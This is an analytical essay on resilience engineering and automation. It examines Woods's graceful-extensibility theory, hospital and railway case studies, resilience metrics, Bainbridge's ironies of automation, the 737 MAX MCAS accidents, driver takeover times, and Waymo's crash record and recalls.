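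However, someone has to rank the requests. If operators spend six seconds looking at each of the 5,000, sorting takes a third of their time, and they can answer exactly 500. At ten seconds each, they can answer only about 330, and robots begin to accumulate in the roads again. The robots could rank their own requests, but only if they can recognise when a new kind of problem is urgent.

The company could also let robots settle more requests without an operator. If they settle 85%, only 750 an hour reach the desk, and no queue forms. Of the three measures, only this one works as fast as the surge. But a robot asks for help when its software has low confidence, so its own decisions are most likely to be wrong in these cases. If 1 in 100 is wrong, the fleet makes about 85 wrong decisions in two hours. A flaw in the robots' shared software could also make far more of them wrong at once.

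Combining these approaches avoids most of their drawbacks. Robots on the pavement could move out of people's way and wait, while operators handle the robots in the road. Letting robots decide to wait is safer than letting them decide whether to cross. The desk would then receive 500 requests an hour, its ordinary load, though deliveries would still be late. The makers have to build the ranking and the waiting behaviour, and give operators the authority to use them, before the surge.

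### Evidence from hospitals

Woods developed the theory from case studies of people at work, most of them from field research in places such as intensive care units and emergency departments. They include cases where people found ways to make up for a brittle system and cases where an organisation lost or used up that ability and failed. Woods also cites a 2011 book on military history by Finkel, which compares matched cases of armies that coped with surprise and armies that did not. This is a stronger design than a single case because it shows what differed between success and failure, but a historian chooses the pairs knowing who won, which could bias the choice.

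The most detailed hospital example is "boarding", in which admitted patients stay in the emergency department because no ward has taken them. In *Colliding Dilemmas*, Stephens, Woods and colleagues drew on observations of how emergency departments deal with other hospital units. They grouped the ways units protect their spare capacity into defensive, autonomous and cooperative strategies.

A unit that acts defensively restricts other units or borrows capacity from them. One intensive care unit delayed or refused patients from the emergency department until emergency staff had finished laboratory tests or intensive treatments. A rule requiring one nurse per intensive care patient may have encouraged this. The practice kept the intensive care unit within its limits, but Stephens and colleagues cite research in which critically ill patients did worse when they were transferred late. Some units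 also reserved beds they did not yet need, a practice known as bed hiding.

An autonomous strategy uses only the unit's own resources. One emergency department, which often held psychiatric patients for long periods, set up a separate area where one nurse could watch up to six of them. Intensive care units decide in advance which patients are "bumpable", meaning they could be moved to a less intensive ward if a sicker patient arrived. Making this decision early takes little effort on an ordinary day and saves time in a crisis.

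In one example of cooperation, an emergency department gave up one of its five treatment areas to house admitted patients, and the inpatient services agreed to staff it with their own nurses. The arrangement freed up emergency department staff and gave the wards somewhere to put patients when they ran out of beds.

These examples support the fifth statement well, since neighbours extended or shrank each other's capacity. The examples are weaker evidence about which strategy is best, because Stephens and colleagues do not count how often each strategy occurred or compare hospitals that favoured different ones. They argue that defensive strategies at best fail to help the whole hospital, but one of their own examples fits this view poorly. An emergency department moved admitted patients into ward corridors without asking the wards first, and a study of the practice found that the patients did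 no worse. Stephens and colleagues accept that some defensive actions may benefit everyone and leave the question to later research.

### Evidence from a failed high-speed train

The Fyra V250, a high-speed train for the route between Amsterdam and Brussels, entered service on 9 December 2012 after years of delay. The operators withdrew every train on 17 January 2013. Ice had torn a base plate off one train, and others kept breaking down. The operators had ended the older service on the route when the new one began, so they had no backup.

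Researchers later compared the history of the project with Woods's ten statements. They collected reports, memos and videos, marked 430 relevant items and narrowed these to 176. They also broke the statements into 24 more specific patterns and found 21 of them in the record.

The two railways had bought the trains under a contract that left design and construction to the manufacturer. This passed the risk to the manufacturer but also kept the railways from seeing problems early, and the manufacturer did not tell them about every defect. Each party protected itself in a way that made it harder for the others to respond.

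The score of 21 out of 24 is less impressive than it sounds. One researcher did all the coding, nobody checked it independently, and everyone knew that the project had failed. The evidence for the first and eighth statements was also thin, with only three or four of the 176 items (about 2%) bearing on each. Many of the matches were for patterns that almost any account of a troubled project would include, such as conflicting goals and excessive optimism.

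The three missing patterns matter more, because they include the theory's most distinctive ideas. The researchers found no sign that anyone on the project had treated capacity for manoeuvre as a quantity or judged risk by how much of it remained. They also found no evidence for the distinction between base and extended capacity. They suggested that capacity for manoeuvre was absent from the record because nobody can yet measure it, and because organisations with too much faith in their plans see no need to look for it. This may be true, but it means the study could have supported the theory without being able to count against it.

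### Could anything refute the theory?

Several of the ten statements could hardly be false. Nobody has seen a unit with unlimited capacity, and if a system has gone thirty years without a serious surprise, a defender can reply that one is still to come. Some definitions are also circular. Woods defines brittleness as too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation, and graceful extensibility as the opposite of brittleness. An investigator can therefore conclude after any collapse that the system lacked graceful extensibility, but this only restates that it collapsed.

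Woods also claims that the theory predicts the effects of proposed changes, including the unexpected ones that follow when people use a new capability for their own purposes. To test this claim, researchers would have to measure the supposed causes before they know the outcome. They could visit twenty help desks, record how much spare staff each has, how quickly its reserves can start and what its neighbours have agreed to do, and publish a ranking of how well each should cope. After the next surge, they could compare the ranking with what happened. If the desks at the top did no better than those at the bottom, either the theory or the way of measuring would be wrong. The hospital and railway studies did not test the theory this way.

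The seventh statement is the easiest to test, since it implies that gains in ordinary efficiency tend to make a system perform worse near its limits. Cutting the desk to 17 operators fits this pattern. A better screen layout that halved the time for each request seems not to fit, because the same 25 operators could then answer 1,500 requests an hour, which would help both on quiet days and in surges. Woods could reply, from his law of stretched systems, that managers will soon use up the gain. A researcher could check this prediction by following desks for a few years after such an improvement.

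Until somebody does this, the theory is more useful as a source of questions than as an explanation. For example, a supervisor who reads the tenth statement might time how long reserves take to arrive, and that measurement is useful whether or not the statement qualifies as a theorem.

### Four ways to measure resilience

Woods proposes measuring the risk of saturation by comparing a unit's remaining capacity for manoeuvre with what current and future demands will require. The help desk can measure most of its remaining capacity by counting its reserves and the additional requests it could handle each hour. But it can only guess at future demands, and that guess by definition leaves out surprises. Other researchers have tried to measure resilience from past performance, interviews or tests.

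Engineers who study earthquakes and other disasters often measure the total performance lost between the start of a disruption and full recovery:

L = ∫ (Q₀ − Q(t)) dt.

Here Q₀ is normal performance and Q(t) is performance at time t. For the robot company, let Q be the number of robots not waiting for help, so Q₀ − Q(t) is the number waiting. In the two-hour surge, the company loses about 153,000 robot-hours without reserves. If 25 reserves join after an hour, it loses about 38,000, a quarter as many, although the peak is nearly the same. The integral captures this difference well, but it also gives the same score to a complete stoppage for one hour and a 10% shortfall for ten hours, which would be very different for a hospital. It also describes only the disruption that occurred, so it mostly measures rebound.

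Woods and the safety engineer John Wreathall borrowed the stress-strain plot from materials science, which shows how far a metal bar stretches (strain) as the force on it (stress) increases. The bar stretches in proportion to the force at first, then deforms in a different way and finally breaks. Stephens and colleagues explain that, similarly, a unit in an organisation first stretches its usual way of working as demand rises, and beyond a certain point it must reorganise or fail. The help desk reaches that point at 750 requests an hour, when it has to rank requests or draw on reserves.

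The curve is useful because it shows separately how far a unit can stretch and how well it can reorganise, which a single score would mix. But nobody can test identical hospitals until they fail, as an engineer can with identical bars. Stretch also has no obvious unit in an organisation. Longer hours, shorter conversations with patients and delayed maintenance are all signs of it, but there is no agreed way to add them up.

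Hollnagel's Resilience Assessment Grid relies on the judgement of people who know the organisation. It covers four abilities: responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating. An assessor writes questions about each one to suit the organisation, such as how quickly reserves can start work or who decides that a surge is over. Staff rate the answers on a scale, and the assessor plots the ratings on a star-shaped chart. Repeating the exercise a year later shows which abilities have grown or declined. The grid can cover matters that performance data don't record. Its weakness follows from Woods's tenth statement, since people who misjudge their own capacity will also misjudge it on a questionnaire.

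The newest measure is for machines. In August 2026 researchers in China and Singapore published *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), which deals with software that plans and carries out physical tasks with the help of a language model. They disturb the task at different severities λ, from 0 to 1, by changing the physical surroundings, the objects or the wording of the instructions. At each severity they calculate five ratios that compare results with minimum standards for progress, completion, recovery effort, stability and safety. A ratio of 1 just meets the standard. They average the K lowest ratios and subtract 1:

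M(λ) = (r₁ + … + r_K)/K − 1.

The stress capacity λ* is the highest severity at which M is still zero or more. The researchers tested ten planning methods on 400 household tasks in a simulator. Half of the results appear below.

| Method | Tasks completed successfully | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Stress capacity λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.85 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.66 |
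| SMART-LLM | 55.7% | 28.2 | 0.40 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.21 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.72 |

CoPAL, Reflexion and SMART-LLM succeed about equally often, but they differ greatly in how much disturbance they tolerate and how much extra work they need to recover. Success rates alone would not show these differences. Improving one quality can also worsen another. Changing a planner to do better under high stress raised its completion score from 0.83 to 0.92 but nearly tripled the extra work it needed to recover.

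The stress capacity, λ*, can hide poor performance. CycleVLA fails almost four tasks in five and still scores higher than Reflexion. Because M is an average, a good result can also conceal a bad one. If K is 2 and the two lowest ratios are 0.7 for safety and 1.4 for progress, M is 0.05, and the method passes at that severity although it misses the safety standard by 30%. The researchers define a stricter check that would catch this, but λ* does not use it. A method that failed at severity 0.4 and passed at 0.8 would also score 0.8, because λ* is the highest severity at which a method passes. All the results come from simulation, and the measure excludes sustained adaptability, which would take much longer to observe.

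### Is a stress test only a test of robustness?

Woods could object that λ* does not measure graceful extensibility. Because the researchers chose the disturbances, their severities and the standards, a high score shows only robustness to those disturbances. Similarly, a help desk that rehearses a tenfold surge every month becomes robust to tenfold surges, but nobody learns what it would do if the phones failed.

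The objection is right that the score doesn't prove a general ability to adapt, but the score may still be evidence of one. A planner that copes with a moved chair by detecting that its plan has failed and making another might cope with a locked door in the same way. To test this, researchers could calculate λ* from half of the kinds of disturbance and check whether it predicts how the same methods rank on the other half, preferably with a second team choosing those disturbances in secret. If the rankings agreed, the score would reflect some general ability to adapt. Otherwise, it would measure only robustness to the listed disturbances and should be called a robustness score.

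Even disturbances that a second team invents in secret are limited by what that team can imagine, but an organisation can also learn from the real surprises it survives. Woods (2018) recommends studying how people catch and resolve surprises before a major accident occurs. The robot company could record every event that its procedures failed to cover, along with how long the operators took to notice it, what they drew on to handle it and how close the desk came to saturation.

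Such evidence accumulates slowly. As with the five-day fleet test, handling five surprises without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 45%. Even that would hold only if later surprises resembled the first five.

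## What changes when machines take over from people who adapt?

Many surprises never reach a company's records because somebody deals with them on the spot. A shopkeeper sees a delivery robot stuck at one of the new kerbs and lifts its front wheels over. The log shows a completed trip, so the makers count the crossing as one the robot can handle. Woods, in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, describes a recurring empirical finding that systems are more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, but fail less often than they would if people in various roles didn't adapt to fill the gaps. A company that automates those people's work may therefore remove a safeguard it did not know it had.

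### Rescues and mistakes in one failure rate

For the robot company, let b be the share of trips that meet a situation the robots cannot handle, h the share of those situations that people rescue, and e the share of trips that people spoil through their own mistakes. The share of trips that fail is

F = b(1 − h) + e.

The company's records usually contain only F. Suppose the company improves the software and then halves the remote staff. The remaining operators are busier and get less practice, so they rescue a smaller share of the robots that need them. With fewer people involved, there are also fewer human mistakes.

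| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trips the robots cannot handle (b) | 2% | 1% |
| Share of those that people rescue (h) | 95% | 80% |
| Failures that nobody rescues, b(1 − h) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Trips that people spoil (e) | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| All failures (F) | 0.4% | 0.25% |

Unrescued failures double even though the software is twice as good, but total failures fall by more than a third because the company has also removed most of the human mistakes. These figures are invented, and with a smaller e the change would have done harm. Woods and the advocates of automation disagree mainly about how large h and e are in real systems and how far h falls once a machine takes over the routine work.

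### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives the classic explanation of why h falls. It is mainly about process plants, where operators were moving from manual control to supervising a computer. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for any of them.

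Operators have to take over when the automation fails, but the automation has stopped them practising the skills they need to do so. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After years of watching a computer control the process, an experienced operator may control it no better than a beginner. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is wrong with the process, so they require more skill than ordinary manual control did.

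Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in seconds must act on much less information. The robot company's remote staff have the same difficulty when they start a call with a camera view of a kerb but no information about the previous ten minutes.

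Automation also leaves people the task of watching for failures. According to the vigilance studies Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

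Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. A company installs the computer because it weighs more factors, more quickly, than a person can, but then asks a person to confirm that the computer is right. Bainbridge called this task impossible, since the operator can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because operators of a system that rarely fails get almost no practice. Simulators help, but trainers cannot simulate faults that nobody knows about, so for those they can only teach general strategies. She also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift. Where failures develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought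 they should not build the plant.

She thought automatic systems should "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the process is beyond control. This seems to conflict with resilience engineering, since Woods wants systems that stretch. Robots that detour around the new kerbs without reporting it keep the deliveries going, but the staff may not learn about the kerbs until no detours are left. The two aims are compatible if the robots report every detour as they make it.

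Bainbridge supported her case with plant experience and a handful of studies, but she did not measure how far the rate of successful rescues falls. She argued that early results could mislead because the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and their successors would not have those skills. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the argument to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

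### Literal-minded machines and the 1987 study

In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about literal-minded machines, which cannot detect whether their model of the world matches the actual world. The delivery robot is literal-minded if it still treats yellow lines as ramps after the city has repainted its kerbs. Its action would be right in the city it was trained for. Woods (2015), in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, contrasts such machines with people, who are sensitive to context, have a stake in the outcome, and therefore end up having to notice the mismatch. Woods (2025) applies Wiener's warning to AI agents.

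Whether people can do that job depends partly on the role the design gives them. In his 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods described a common plan for expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to problems such as diagnosis. The program asks for data, the user collects it, the program offers a solution, and the user accepts or rejects it. The user is responsible for the result but has taken little part in reaching it. Woods feared that users would either reject almost everything or stop overriding the machine because the consequences of a wrong override would be too serious for them. The second habit resembles automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system even when other information contradicts it.

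Woods also quoted a complaint about software that laid out integrated circuits by itself but left five wires unconnected for the engineer to fix. The engineer did not know why the program had placed anything where it did, so he had to rethink the entire layout.

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians using an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The system was designed to use the technicians as data gatherers, but they met situations outside the program's competence, special conditions, instructions that left out necessary details, and errors they had to recover from. To handle these, they had to know the equipment and think about the fault for themselves. Technicians who took an active part in the diagnosis did better than those who passively followed the program.

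The expert system depended on technicians having knowledge that its design did not require of them. A manager who replaced them with cheaper staff who could only read meters would have been following the design, but would probably have got worse results. The study covered only one program from the 1980s, so it cannot show how strongly other systems depend on their users.

### The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents

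A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) treats them as a modern case of the literal-minded machine.

Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down if the aircraft pitched up too far. MCAS did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It activated based on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, using data from a single sensor.

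1. The sensor reported a dangerously high angle while the aircraft was flying normally. MCAS did not compare it with a second sensor, so it treated the reading as true.
2. MCAS pushed the nose down, which would have been the right action if the reading had been correct.
3. The pilots tried to bring the nose back up, but MCAS had about twice their authority over pitch. It also moved the stabiliser faster than they could with the electric switches on the control column.
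4. MCAS could stop after 10 seconds, but it started again 5 seconds later for as long as the false reading lasted.
5. The Lion Air pilots had no way to know what they were fighting. Boeing had not described MCAS by name in manuals or training, and an alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors did not work on 80% of the MAX fleet.
6. By the time of the second accident, pilots had a recommended procedure, which was to switch off the electric trim and move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. The Ethiopian crew could not overcome the force of the air on the tail this way. They switched the electric trim back on, which also reactivated MCAS.

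These weaknesses were much worse together than any one of them alone. If MCAS had been weaker, the pilots could have overpowered it despite the bad sensor. Even with MCAS as strong as it was, they would have had a much better chance if the cockpit had shown clearly that it was moving the stabiliser and they had been able to stop it without losing their own electric trim.

The official investigations support most of this account. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the Indonesian report on the Lion Air accident, also found that the faulty sensor was the only data feed to a system Boeing had not disclosed. But the Indonesian investigators attributed the accident to a wider range of causes than Dekker and Woods do. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) counts nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report. According to AVweb's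 *Lion Air*, these included a miscalibrated sensor that maintenance staff had not detected and gaps in the pilots' training and teamwork.

Dekker and Woods are wrong that MCAS was not part of the aircraft's safety case. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's hazard assessments had relied on assumptions about how pilots would recognise and respond to unintended MCAS operation. The pilots in the accidents did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB added that the US regulator's guidance allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several alerts going off at once.

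This correction makes the case more relevant to Woods's finding. Boeing accounted for human adaptation in its safety assessment, but it assumed a high value of h without checking that value in a cockpit with many simultaneous warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the NTSB wanted better tools for validating such assumptions and similar reassessments of most other passenger aircraft.

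When people keep a fault from causing an accident, the system improves only if someone learns what the fault was. The Lion Air aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, after maintenance staff installed the faulty sensor, but that crew landed. According to KNKT, the defect entry after the flight was incomplete and nobody corrected the fault. The aircraft crashed the next day, when another crew faced the same fault.

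### How quickly can people take back control?

Car researchers have measured takeovers more systematically than anyone else. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself while the driver reads or watches a film, and it signals the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on this handover and defines takeover time as the time from the car's signal to the driver's first conscious steering or braking.

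One analysis of 520 cases in the review found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another analysis, of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, found an average of 1.14 seconds. Results from simulators and real cars can therefore differ greatly. The manufacturers' drivers may also have been watching the road more closely than an owner watching a film would.

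In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take back control from the automation in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added only 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. That experiment found no significant effect of age, although another found that older drivers took longer than younger ones.

An average does not show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for safety. Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take over, during which a car at 120 kilometres an hour travels 233 metres. In one study, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape with a long tail of slow responses, about 8% of them would have needed more than 7 seconds. The scenario was not urgent, so some of them might have reacted faster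 in an emergency.

Drivers also need time after they touch the controls, because a quick first movement may be a poor one. An early experiment found that people given 7 seconds still understood little of the traffic around them. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulator experiment with three traffic densities and three side tasks, therefore measures reaction time separately from takeover quality. Liang and colleagues averaged the time limits that earlier studies recommended and got 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They also warn against very early requests, which drivers may mistake for false alarms. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin, but predictions from a driver's mental state are still at an early stage.

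All these figures describe takeovers that begin with a request, which is a favourable case because the car has detected its own limit and alerted the driver. MCAS issued no such request, and neither would a robot that drove at a repainted kerb without detecting a problem. Without a request, a person has to notice the problem before the takeover time starts, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention applies to that monitoring.

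### People also cause accidents

None of this shows that people should keep the work. They get tired, drunk and distracted, and on the road these failings kill many more people than the unusual situations a machine might mishandle. Automation could reduce h considerably and still save lives if e is large enough. Robotaxi companies, which still have people do some of the work from remote assistance centres, now have crash records that provide direct evidence on this trade-off.

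Supporters of self-driving cars often cite a US government figure that human drivers cause 94% of crashes. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, the automation researcher Cummings, who had advised the agency behind the figure, points out that the agency described the driver's error as "the last event in the crash causal chain", not as the cause. Poor lighting or bad road design may also have contributed. Cummings adds that automation moves human error from drivers to programmers instead of removing it.

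She is right that the 94% does not measure the share of crashes a machine would prevent. Still, a more attentive driver might have avoided a crash on a badly lit road, so her objection does not show that e is small. Moving errors from drivers to programmers has advantages as well as disadvantages. A mistake in shared software affects every car, but so does a correction, whereas a million drivers would each have to learn to brake earlier.

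A defender of automation can also argue that the 737 MAX shows only that one function was badly designed, and that ordinary engineering, such as a second sensor, would have fixed it. Dekker and Woods reply that accidents with the same pattern keep happening in different industries, so fixing each one separately is not enough. However, they rely on selected accidents and do not count the flights on which powerful automation worked correctly or prevented a crash. The cases do show that a powerful automated function needs reliable input and a practical way for people to stop it.

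Rescues are easy to overcount too. When a remote operator stops a robot at the edge of a road, whoever writes the report will probably credit her with preventing an accident, although the robot might have stopped by itself half a second later. If operators intervene 1,000 times a year and only 50 of those robots would have hit something, counting every intervention as a rescue exaggerates the benefit twentyfold. In hindsight, investigators can also easily judge a reasonable response under pressure to be a mistake. Estimates of both h and e from incident reports are therefore likely to be too high.

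### Evidence that could separate the two views

Replaying interventions would give a better estimate of h. The robot company could use the log from before each intervention to simulate what the robot would have done without the operator's command. The results would show which interventions were necessary, which were needless and which made matters worse. The method is least reliable for unfamiliar conditions, because the simulator may not represent them.

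Logs would also miss the shopkeeper's help, so the company would need observers on the street. They could follow a random sample of trips and note every time a person helps, steps around or restarts a robot. If they found hardly any help beyond what the logs already showed, Woods's finding would not apply to this fleet. If one completed trip in 50 had depended on a passer-by, the company would know that its success rate partly reflected the help its robots received.

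The most direct test is for the company to introduce the new software and smaller staff in randomly chosen districts and keep the old arrangement in the others. Woods would expect the automated districts to do better on ordinary days and much worse when something new happens. An advocate of automation could agree and still expect those districts to have fewer failures over the whole year.

Both could be right about how the arrangements perform on a given day and still disagree about which is better over a year. Suppose 100 deliveries fail on an ordinary day under the old arrangement and 60 under the new one, while on a day like the one with the new kerbs, 1,000 fail under the old arrangement and 5,000 under the new one. The new arrangement prevents 40 failures on each ordinary day and adds 4,000 on each bad one. Over a year, it has fewer failures in total if there are three bad days and more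 if there are four. If bad days occur at random, on average four times a year, a one-year trial has about a 43% chance of containing three or fewer and so favouring the new arrangement, even though it is worse in the long run. A more reliable trial would need to last several years or cover several cities whose bad days occur independently.

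## What has robotaxi service shown as it has grown?

Nobody has run such a trial with robotaxis. The closest substitute is the record of Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020 and now operates in 15 US metropolitan areas. Its cars have driven far enough that their crashes can be compared with those of human drivers, and its filings with regulators describe several occasions when the cars failed to handle something new.

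### Crash rates compared with human drivers

According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company publishes its own comparison with human drivers. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers, published a separate comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

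| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, July 2021 to December 2024 |
| Places | Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix, San Francisco Bay Area | Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix, San Francisco |
| Human benchmark | Police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas, with an allowance for unreported injuries | 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas and years |
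| Crashes a person would report to the police | Not given | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with an injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | Not given |

The IIHS researchers analyzed 736 crash reports that companies had filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The analysis was independent of Waymo, but the crash data came from the industry.

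These differences are too large to be explained by chance. Smart Cities Dive reports IIHS rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. At Waymo's rate, 50 million miles would produce about 64 crashes. If crashes are independent, the 95% interval around 64 is 49 to 82, or a reduction of between 60% and 76%. The 95% reduction Waymo reports for serious crashes is based on far fewer events. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* puts the difference at 55 crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 3 where the benchmark predicts 58. The interval for that reduction is roughly 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

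For less serious crashes, the choice of human benchmark affects the result more than chance does. People don't report every minor injury to the police, whereas Waymo has to report every crash to NHTSA, so Waymo applies a 32% correction to the human figure. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about three-quarters instead of 82%. The IIHS instead had to decide which of Waymo's many minor collisions a person would have reported.

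Differences in police reporting may also explain some of the variation between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) noted that the Austin sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco result might reflect inconsistent police reporting. If the police in one city record fewer minor crashes, its human drivers look safer than they are.

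Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. The objection is fair if the figures are used to measure the driving software alone, but a city that wants fewer injuries should still compare robotaxis with the drivers it actually has. Waymo's cars were also rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, which emergency braking can't easily explain.

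Neither comparison establishes how often robotaxis are involved in deaths. Waymo's 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only to a record without deaths. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's Phoenix service, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, was hit by another car and died. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and Clubic reports that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse deaths separately.

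Waymo's comparison also covers only five places, where it hardly ever snows, and leaves out freeways, where Waymo later had some of its worst trouble. The company acknowledges in Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* that the comparison doesn't fully account for the time of day.

Raw crash counts are a poor substitute for these rates. Waymo's cars were in 797 reported crashes in six months, according to Infobae, but the federal definition of a crash includes any physical contact. In Phoenix, 40% of collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road, even though its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

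### Gates and chains

Koopman told Infobae that company safety dashboards can work as public relations, playing down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Recall reports, which NHTSA publishes, are a partial remedy, although the manufacturer writes them itself. In the United States, a manufacturer files one when it decides that a vehicle has a safety defect. Waymo owns all its cars, so its recalls usually record a software change that it is making or has already made.

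In the first of these cases, Waymo's cars sometimes drove into chains and gates across the road because their software detected the barriers poorly or responded to them incorrectly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. Waymo released improved software on 7 November 2024, had it in every car by 26 December, and filed the recall for 1,212 vehicles the following May. It mentions no limit on where the cars could drive before they were updated.

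The last collision on the list happened on 11 December, while Waymo was still installing the update. Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that NHTSA later ended its investigation. Waymo claims only that the update made such collisions much less likely, but it seems to have worked, since none of the company's later recalls in this history concerns gates or chains.

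### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* reports that hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled and blocked traffic. According to Waymo's explanation, reported by the local news site SFist, the cars had asked remote staff for confirmation before proceeding at intersections without working lights, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff could not keep up. This is the same kind of saturation as at the help desk in a tenfold surge.

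Koopman told Yoshida in an interview that it was a common-cause failure, because computer drivers all react the same way. Even if 98% of a thousand cars cope, 20 are left stopped in the road during an emergency, when fire engines need to get through.

Waymo's recall reports on the other cases do not describe the cause of the stalls, an interim limit or a repair. A fix would also be hard to judge, because the next comparable test is another large power cut. Koopman proposed a full rehearsal in San Francisco, modelled on the emergency exercises that US airports must hold every three years. Those exercises reveal errors such as a wrong hospital telephone number, which a simulation would include only if somebody already knew about it.

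### School buses

The power cut changed the cars' surroundings, whereas in the school bus case Waymo changed the software. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's software followed this rule and also had a feature that moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses.

In August 2025 Waymo released a software version with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear its path. The software already had a feature for priority vehicles, which had not caused this behaviour before. Engineers who tested the new predictions alone might have found them better than the old ones.

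Waymo detected the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November they installed a fix outside the normal release schedule. In December Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

The school district in Austin, Texas, also wanted an interim limit. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reported that the district had recorded 19 violations since the school year began, including one in which a pupil was still crossing the road. On 20 November the district asked Waymo to stop driving there during the hours when pupils board and leave buses. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), and the district had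 counted a 20th citation by 1 December. Waymo's safety chief told KSAT that the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

More cases followed in January. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

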